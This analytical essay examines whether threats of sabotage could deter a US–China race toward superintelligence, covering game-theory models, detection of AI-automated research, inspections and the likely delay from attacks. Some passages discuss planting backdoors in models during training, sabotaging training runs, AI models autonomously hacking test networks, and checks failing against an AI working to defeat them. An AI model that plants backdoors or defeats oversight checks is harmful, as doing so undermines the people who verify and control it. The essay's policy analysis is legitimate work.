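In practice, each government could be both bidder and rival, and holding back might let the other side win. Suppose the bidder thinks that if it holds back, there is a 30% chance that a rival will get there first and cause it a loss of 100. Assuming for simplicity that going ahead removes this danger, the punishment needed to deter the bidder rises from 77 to about 120. A threat that would deter a state seeking only to gain can therefore fail to deter one that also fears losing.

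The prisoner's dilemma is a standard economic model of this kind of trap. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the model to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to take over most or all of the thinking that economies and armed forces need. Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risks and makes the resulting AGI riskier. Exactly one country gets AGI first and benefits more, but the other still benefits from adopting the technology.

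Both states tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The game does not include sabotage, so it shows that two states can get stuck in a dangerous race even if neither can sabotage the other's data centres.

Root (2026) adds sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His first game is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Both countries get the highest economic growth if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. Each country does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates or sabotages. Neither can therefore improve its position by stopping alone, even though both would be better off if they both stopped.

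This result supports MAIM less than it may seem to. Root's equilibrium supports the prediction that states will want to sabotage each other, but if deterrence works, they rarely have to. Deterrence depends on a conditional offer to refrain from sabotage if the other state shows restraint. Players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't make that offer, because neither can wait to see what the other does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows that states might escalate by attacking each other, or that the threat alone might lead them to police themselves. For the arrangement to be stable, each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

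Tabletop exercises give a little evidence for the more violent outcome. Abecassis reports that American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and that both kept progressing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game risk much less than governments do.

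Root then adds three complications, each of which makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. One is the arrival of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs. These weapons make winning more valuable and losing more frightening, so in the bidder's inequality both G and the danger of holding back grow.

Repetition is another, more surprising complication, because repeated play is the standard way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperation gives each state 3 points a round, mutual sabotage gives each 1, and sabotaging a cooperative partner gives the saboteur 5. If each state cooperates until the other cheats and then never again, a state that cheats gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If cheating instead brings a breakthrough worth 100 points, that chance must be about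 98%, and a decisive breakthrough might leave the victim no later round in which to respond. These figures are not Root's, but they show how a large enough prize can cancel the usual benefit of repetition. They also suggest that repetition should work better for disputes over lesser AI projects, where no single round decides everything.

Root's third complication is that a state may strike preemptively, which brings back the pressure to strike first that insecure nuclear arsenals create. The threat then no longer penalizes bidding, because a state may expect an attack whether or not it bids. Compliance loses its value, as it did with false alarms.

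Only Root's last extension favours cooperation. He adds cumulative risks that both countries share, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for them to cooperate on nonproliferation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, shows how large a shared risk must be before a state prefers to stop racing if its rival has stopped. Let W be the value of winning with a controllable AI, d the harm if the winner loses control, and r the probability of that happening. Racing on alone is worth (1 − r)W − rd, which is negative once r exceeds W/(W + d). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. Above the threshold, the essay identifies the game as a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. It is then a stable outcome for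 both states to stop, but also for both to race.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of China does not by itself rule out an agreement. But that fear does affect how confident each side must be that the other will stop. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state should stop when it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to stop. If losing is five times as bad, that figure rises to 71%. Monitoring could supply some of that confidence, and so could the ability to sabotage a secret project, because a state with that ability has less to fear from being deceived.

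Views of the real payoffs differ widely. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That cannot be true if Root's one-shot payoffs are right. A shared danger could reconcile the two views, but only if both governments believe in it. Even then, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the United States and China might still rush recklessly to superintelligence for economic reasons if they could credibly promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage over each other. A threat aimed only at bids for dominance would not change the economic part of G.

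## Seeing a dangerous project in time

A threat of sabotage depends on what a rival can see of a project. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the research inside is aimed at superintelligence or a better chatbot.

### What a rival can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they are so big and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other clues, including infrared images and the records of suppliers, who sell data centres many specialised parts besides AI chips. A foreign government could use such clues to estimate the amount and location of a country's computing power.

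It is much harder to see what anyone does with that computing power. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because progress may also come from better algorithms, new model architectures or ways of learning more from the same data. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and equipment than American companies used for their leading models, and its developers partly credited their algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. They found out about it because DeepSeek released it, which a state making a secret bid would not do.

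A company's use of its own models leaves even fewer traces. A data center would look much the same from above whether its chips were serving millions of customers or running thousands of automated AI researchers. Arnold fears that a government might miss a powerful new architecture, or that it might mistake chips meant for a national cloud service for a dangerous project and attack.

Arnold also thinks that China can monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. When he wrote in August 2025, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, and security was lax even at the largest. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign observers, but they are harder for foreign spies to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. If he is right, MAIM would restrain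 American projects more than Chinese ones, even though it is supposed to be mutual.

Better spying would help, but a spy who can monitor a project can often steal it too. A government that catches a spy cannot easily tell which he intended, and has reason to shut him out in either case. Arnold adds that a state may spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is, to avoid sabotage.

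### A red line approached by degrees

The clearest red line Hendrycks has proposed is an intelligence recursion. Most people would recognize one if they saw it, but companies are approaching it gradually by handing a little more of their AI research to AI each month. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes steps that are each too small to justify a response.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work Claude does. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, the company estimated that Claude was leading about 26% of all its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

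The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic made the estimate. The company used a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude's ratings could be somewhat inaccurate without changing the direction of the trend, but a government deciding whether to attack would want more reliable evidence.

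Anthropic had not crossed the line, as Hendrycks defines it, in August. It is hard to say what a rival should do as AI's share of the work rises, because that share is a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is only 1.35 times as fast when f is 26% and twice as fast at 50%, but 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Real gains would be smaller, because AI systems take time to work and experiments need chips. Still, the formula shows how a steady rise in automation could produce most of its acceleration near the end, when a rival has the least time to react.

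The work that remains for people is mostly judgment, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic tested various models' judgment on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showing them the work up to that point and asking what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher did badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall, but it does suggest that the remaining human part of the work is gradually shrinking too.

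One alternative is to draw the line at a model's capabilities, before anyone uses it for AI research. Abecassis argues that this would be difficult because training a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research, so the line would have to cover much ordinary development. Abecassis adds that even developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given skill, and that they can add capabilities after the main training.

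A proposal from OpenAI has the last of these problems. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its models much better researchers.

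### How much time a recursion would leave

Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, which he thinks is long enough for rivals to discover and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that others think a recursion could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He also thinks that waiting until automated researchers are at work means waiting until the last possible moment, which leaves little room for error. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has run a recursion, so these projections depend on guesses about, for example, how long experiments would take if no person had to wait for the results.

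Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI state the requirement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: rivals must detect and respond to a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. A small calculation shows what this means for a recursion. Let T be the number of months from its start to superintelligence, and R the number of months a rival needs to confirm what it has found, decide what to do and attack. If the rival has a probability h of noticing the recursion in any given month, the probability that it notices in time is

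1 − (1 − h)^(T − R).

If R is two months, the results are as follows:

| Monthly chance of noticing (h) | T = 3 months | T = 6 months | T = 12 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |

The projected range of "months to years" includes every duration in the table. A rival with a 20% chance of noticing each month would almost certainly catch a two-year recursion and would probably miss a three-month one. In the earlier example, a threat of sabotage alone needed a 91% chance of stopping the project. If the recursion took a year, the chance would fall short of that even if sabotage always succeeded after detection. So Hendrycks and Khoja could be right about the projections, and the threat could still be too weak.

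Gradual progress gives a rival some warning. A government that has watched AI's share of research climb for a year can prepare its options, and settle who may approve them, before the recursion starts. If this cuts R from two months to one, the chance of catching a three-month recursion rises from 20% to 36%. But the warning may be faint. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

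### Threatening without inspections

Inspections would make a state more likely to notice a dangerous project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to help persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot make a credible threat without a red line it can monitor. If it needs inspections to monitor that line, it cannot credibly threaten sabotage to get them.

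As a possible solution, he considers threatening something easier to find, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the other side lets inspectors in. He thinks this would be unprecedented, and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. Anything a state disclosed under such pressure would also need very careful checking.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. Even so, no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people while using deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague to be useful to a rival, and give "AGI" as an example.

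These comparisons answer a different difficulty from the one Abecassis raises, because in a recursion the rival may not know that anything has happened. Everyone would know that the American grid had gone down, even if nobody knew beforehand how much damage would bring retaliation, and courts apply "reasonable" after hearing evidence about what somebody did. Ambiguity can make a state cautious about approaching a line, but it doesn't help a rival discover that the state has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja also count on the early rungs of the escalation ladder to show where the line is, but a rival can use those only against a project it already suspects.

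The problem is probably less circular than Abecassis suggests, because a government can spy before it makes any threat and without setting a red line. It might learn enough from spies and satellites to ask to inspect a particular site. If the owner refuses, the government can impose a mild penalty, since it can observe the refusal even though it could not observe the recursion. A refusal is weak evidence of recursion, though, because the company may only be protecting trade secrets. This approach could produce some inspections, but probably slowly, which is a serious weakness if there are only a few months to act.

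### Drawing the line at chips

MIRI's researchers would rather draw the red line at activity a rival can see. Abecassis suggests advanced chip manufacturing, or the concentration of computing power in data centres that frontier AI requires. This would aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether, rather than deter only its last and most dangerous step. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen their breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip plants. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries reduced their fleets, even destroying existing ships. Rivals would have much more time to notice if a state had to rebuild its chip plants before it could start a recursion.

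Abecassis acknowledges that such limits would delay other benefits of AI, because the chips that could run a recursion can also help to develop drugs or run ordinary businesses. In the model, this raises H, the cost of halting. If obeying the limit costs the bidder 30, and nothing else changes, the punishment needed to deter it rises from 77 to about 120. But a breach would also be easier to see. If that raises the bidder's estimate of the probability of an attack from 0.7 to 0.95, the necessary punishment falls to about 71, slightly less than the 77 needed without the limit. An early line can therefore be worth drawing, provided that rivals really would attack over a chip factory that has not yet harmed anyone.

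Limits on computing power also weaken over time. Suppose a country is allowed an eighth of the computing power that a recursion needs. If better methods halve that requirement every year, the limit stops working after three years. The same progress puts dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller groups. Barnett and Scher also worry about small amounts of further training on existing models, which foreign governments could find very difficult to notice or prevent.

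They add that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with little computing power. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion looks difficult because somebody could copy a model's files beforehand. The longer governments wait, the less a limit on chips achieves by itself. Claude already leads a quarter of the research at one company, so some of the time for acting has passed.

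Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use the inspections that MAIM encourages to agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. They would begin with a line that is hard to see and move it earlier as states learn more about each other. MIRI's order is the reverse, beginning with chips. That requires governments to give up more at the start but depends much less on knowing what happens inside a laboratory.

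### What inspectors could check

Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might find chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking each chip from the factory to its owner, because detecting rogue data centres looks difficult. Security cameras could show whether anyone removed chips or tampered with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes checking the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. These checks could uncover hidden rooms full of chips.

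Developers are getting better at spreading AI training over many small sites, which makes it harder to find a hidden project with satellites or inspections. Tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could still work. A whistleblower might also reveal what a project is for, which counting its chips can't do.

Inspectors would need access to the company to learn whether people still direct the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September release that included the 26% estimate, also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. For now, according to CSET, almost all evidence about the automation of AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

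METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, has already had a closer look at Anthropic than most outsiders have. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed employees and studied internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI accounted for much of the increase.

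Even with this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public report as having several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. A Chinese inspector would presumably see less than an invited American nonprofit, and Anthropic would have more reason to worry about what the inspector reported back. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret the evidence, a foreign government should not expect inspections to reveal a clear moment when a recursion begins.

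The Decoder reports that Anthropic has argued for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that withstand a highly capable AI system working against them. That is a reason to start with the simplest checks soon. Barnett and Scher suggest that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking every AI chip right away, although inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold.

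## What sabotage can stop, and for how long

A rival that notices a dangerous project in time still has to stop it, and many attacks would only delay it. A delay matters more the longer it lasts compared with the bidder's lead, so much depends on how long repairs take.

### How long a delay has to be

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts sabotage of American AI as effective if it delays it by at least six months. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay would have roughly cancelled the American lead if China had kept working while the Americans made repairs.

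Such a delay gives a state that fears domination much of what it wants. It is less useful to a state that fears loss of control, because an uncontrollable system is just as dangerous six months later, unless somebody uses the time to make it safer.

Attackers can also strike more than once. A project that loses one month to sabotage for every four months of work runs at 80% of its normal speed, similar to the slowdown in the tabletop exercises Abecassis described. A project that loses eighteen months for every six months of work runs at 25%, which gives rivals years to catch up or negotiate.

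### What happened to nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Foreign governments learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors dismantled it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid had set off a weapons programme that did not exist before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route.

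Israel had more lasting success in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor in 2007. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011, so the bombing may not be the only reason.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage by software. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. That was about 1,000 machines, and Iran replaced them within months.

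Iran suffered much heavier attacks in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. After the strikes, international inspectors could not confirm the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes also did not settle the conflict. American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran again in a war that began in February 2026, whatever part the nuclear programme played in that decision.

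In Iraq and Iran, the attackers could destroy buildings and machines, but the engineers' knowledge largely survived, and in Iran the uranium may have too. An AI project's researchers and saved models would be just as hard to eliminate, and a saved model is much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium. But its machinery is more exposed, because the largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, while Iran could fit a centrifuge plant inside a mountain.

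### Training runs

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some covert attacks on training to go unnoticed, because the results of training are hard to predict even without an attack. Abecassis thinks that developers could well notice such attacks, since they track a model's performance closely during the main stage of training, and that they could then go back to the last version they trust.

The time lost depends mainly on how late the developers notice the damage. They save copies of a model throughout training, so if the damage begins in week six and they find it in week nine, they lose three weeks, plus the time spent looking for the cause. If it begins at the start of a three-month run and they find it only at the end, they lose three months plus the investigation. A single attack of this kind can't cause a much longer delay unless the developers fail to work out what went wrong.

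Training a large AI model already involves frequent breakdowns. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. These were ordinary faults, and a clever saboteur would cause worse ones, but saved copies of the model and spare machines help developers recover from both.

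An intelligence recursion would be harder to disrupt this way than a single training run, because it would consist of many separate experiments and ruining one would matter little. A saboteur would have to make results unreliable across the whole project, and the more errors there were, the sooner somebody would probably notice them.

Doubt about whether a model can be trusted may last longer than any damage from sabotage. Delaney suggests that China could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an outsider can exploit, or simply claim to have planted one. The American government might then refuse to trust the model with military work, and without using the model that way, it would struggle to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The developer would have to search the model for a flaw that may not exist, or train a new model from a copy it trusts.

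### Data centres in wartime

The 2026 war gives some idea of how long a physical attack can keep a data centre out of action. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water used against the fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies normally protect customers from failures by keeping spare capacity at other sites nearby. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

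AWS had still not fully restored its services six months after the Iranian strikes. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that AWS could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. The company was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

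An AI developer would find it harder to move its work. A bank's website can run on spare servers in another country, but work that fills a one-gigawatt data centre needs another data centre of about that size. Haranas quotes the head of an AWS partner company as saying that computing capacity is already scarce. A developer with several large sites could still avoid delays to its most important research by moving it to the surviving sites and no longer serving some customers, though it would lose revenue.

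A government in a hurry might also rebuild faster than Amazon did in a war zone. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI set up 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, though it already had a factory building and could buy the chips. Larger projects take longer. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that work on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site costing $30 billion, began in 2025, and that the first fifth of its capacity was due in 2026. Replacing a large AI site might therefore take from four months to a few years, depending heavily on chip supply.

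Iran was also attacking targets near its own territory. A conventional Chinese strike on a data centre in the middle of the United States would be far harder to carry out, even if Chinese leaders were willing to order it.

### Power and chips

Cutting off a data centre's electricity stops most of its work without destroying the chips. Operators might restart a power plant within hours or days if hackers have only shut it down. Replacing a large transformer through normal orders can take two years or more, but a determined government would take one from somewhere else or bring in mobile generators, as xAI did in Memphis. An attack on the power supply alone would probably delay a well-funded project by weeks or months.

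Delaney also considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage the grid and electronics over a wide area. He thinks it could set AI back by years. But it would also cut power to homes and hospitals across much of the country, so the United States would see it as a nuclear attack on its whole society.

Attacks on the chip supply take effect slowly but could last for years. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and replacing a chip factory takes a long time. Taiwan's TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. An AI project would keep the chips it already had, so the loss of a factory would limit the project's growth over the following years but not its immediate research. An attack could therefore hold back a state that was still collecting hardware, but it would do little against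 a recursion already under way. It would also cause chip shortages for most of the world, probably including the attacker.

### Burying the hardware or spreading it out

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project. They say that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, or four and a half to seven and a half years if an ordinary site takes eighteen months. They put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be almost impossible. Insiders and hackers would remain a threat, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

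The extra time is a bigger obstacle than the money. Haranas reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. A superpower could therefore afford several hundred billion if it thought its survival was at stake. But a state that stopped work until its bunker was ready would delay itself by three to six years, longer than most sabotage would. It would do better to continue above ground while it built the bunker, and hope that rivals did not attack first.

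The UAE is already changing its plans because of the Iranian attacks. It had intended to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, starting with Stargate UAE, on a single 26-square-kilometre site. According to The Straits Times, it will now probably spread much of the project across the country, and officials are considering putting some of it underground. The new design includes drone and missile interceptors, and probably backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. The effect on the project's cost and timing is unclear.

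Spreading a project's chips across several sites makes it less likely to lose them all in an attack, but more likely to lose some. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of destroying any given site. A project with all its chips at one site has an 80% chance of losing them all. If it divides them equally among ten sites and the outcomes are independent, that chance falls to about 11%, but on average only two sites survive. Work that would have taken a year with ten sites then takes about five, so the project may survive the attack and still fall years behind. But the attacker has to strike ten sites instead of one, which is a much larger act of war.

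Dispersal also makes cyberattacks harder. Abecassis points out that different sites may have different hardware and operators, so somebody would probably notice an attack and switch off machines before it reached them all.

Developers can already train a model at more than one site, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Wildeford and Delaney expect multi-site training and better algorithms to make AI projects less dependent on particular buildings. Delaney says computing power is, for now, very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. He also says that if the United States took the time to protect its projects, China might catch up.

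### What AI-driven hacking changes

AI is making it easier to break into computer networks. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and it had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An AI model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

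AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter little here, because a government could use its own model without them. The absence of defenders matters much more, because a company running an intelligence recursion would presumably use its best models to guard its network, and they might be better than the attacker's.

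For now, attackers seem to benefit more from AI than defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. By November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) notes that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so better basic security would still prevent many of these attacks.

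Getting into a network is only the first step in stopping a project. If a saboteur has a 50% chance of getting in and then a 20% chance of causing a long enough delay, the overall chance of success is 10%. If AI makes getting in certain, the overall chance rises to only 20%, far below the 91% needed in the earlier example for denial alone to deter the bidder. AI could also make a long enough delay more likely, perhaps by keeping up cheap attacks for months, but it could help the victim find and repair the damage too.

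Easier hacking may therefore add more possible saboteurs without lengthening the delay from sabotage by much. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. If hacking tools keep improving, smaller states could also attempt sabotage.

### After training is finished

Destroying a data centre does the most damage while a model is still in training, because the project loses the hardware it needs to finish. Once the model is finished, the owner can keep copies in many places, including offline. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, so after an attack the owner can load a copy onto whatever machines remain.

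Attacks on hardware can still limit how much work the model does. In the example of a recursion with 10,000 AI researchers, destroying 90% of the chips would leave enough to run about 1,000 of them, with fewer chips for their experiments. That could slow the research considerably. But if the model has already found a reliable way to track submarines, its owner will still have the method after the chips are destroyed.

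Copying a model would offer less protection against a backdoor. If a saboteur plants one during training and nobody finds it, every copy of the finished model contains it.

Stealing a model's weights does not stop a project, because the owner keeps a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues still list theft among the covert steps on their escalation ladder. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Delaney cautions that China might not be able to compete even with the same models, because it has less computing power. Theft can reduce the fear of domination, but it does not prevent a loss of control, and it may make one more likely because a second state can then run the same dangerous system.

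Sabotage cannot recover a model's weights once a developer has published them, because anyone may have downloaded them, including criminals. Martin reports that the NCSC lists cheap, capable open models among the reasons cyberattacks now cost less. A state that wants to keep such a model from spreading has to act before its release.

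## Whether states would carry out the threat, and whether the target would yield

A government that could delay a rival's AI project by six months might decide that the risk was too great, and a rival that suffered such an attack might rebuild and carry on. Delaney puts numbers on both doubts. He imagines that the United States leads in AI and that China threatens to sabotage its projects, and he reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims:

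- China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If China expects this, it will attack, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and he says others disagree on many details. They are still useful, because anyone who doubts MAIM can use them to say which claim they doubt and by how much.

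### What the 25% depends on

Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but multiplying his three 60% figures doesn't require that. Each figure is already conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the multiplication is correct however closely the claims are linked. Whoever makes the estimates may forget this condition, because it takes some effort to picture an American government that China has already attacked rather than the one in office today. If the three figures were estimated without the condition, the chance that all three claims are true could be anything from zero to 60%.

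If the claims are correlated, the result could be higher or lower. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Washington would yield, and Chinese intelligence can partly predict whether it would. China attacks with 80% probability if Washington would yield and 30% if it would fight. The overall chance of an attack is still 60%, but Washington would yield in 80% of the cases where China attacks, which raises the combined probability from 25% to about 34%.

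High stakes work in the opposite direction, because the more decisive superintelligence looks, the more reason China has to attack and the less willing the United States is to give it up. Suppose the stakes look high half the time. China then attacks with 80% probability and the United States yields with 40%, and these probabilities are swapped when the stakes look low. Both still average 60%, but the combined probability falls to about 22%. Small errors in the estimates matter at least as much. Raising all three original estimates by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

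The 25% is an odd measure of deterrence because it counts only cases in which China attacks. If the threat convinced the United States not to race, China would have no need to attack. Delaney recognises this, and says that an American government that expected both an attack and its own retreat might do best not to race, at least not visibly. His figures make more sense as a forecast of what would happen if the United States did race: a 25% chance that China attacks and Washington backs down, a 17% chance that China attacks and Washington carries on, and a 58% chance that no attack causes a serious delay. A president who believed this forecast would put the chance of serious sabotage at 42%, the same as the probability of failure in the earlier example, where sabotage without further punishment fell far short of deterring the bidder.

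### What China expects

Delaney uses "losing almost all its power" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. Either American domination or an AI that escaped control could cause this.

China's nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the United States could dominate it. China can protect the computers that control its missiles from hackers by keeping them off every outside network. Delaney considers more exotic methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks they would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive, and China would probably launch them. He also points out that even a country certain to win any confrontation might suffer heavy losses, so the United States might prefer to trade with a weaker China and keep growing richer. That is a reasonable prediction about American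 interests, but few governments would rely on it for their survival.

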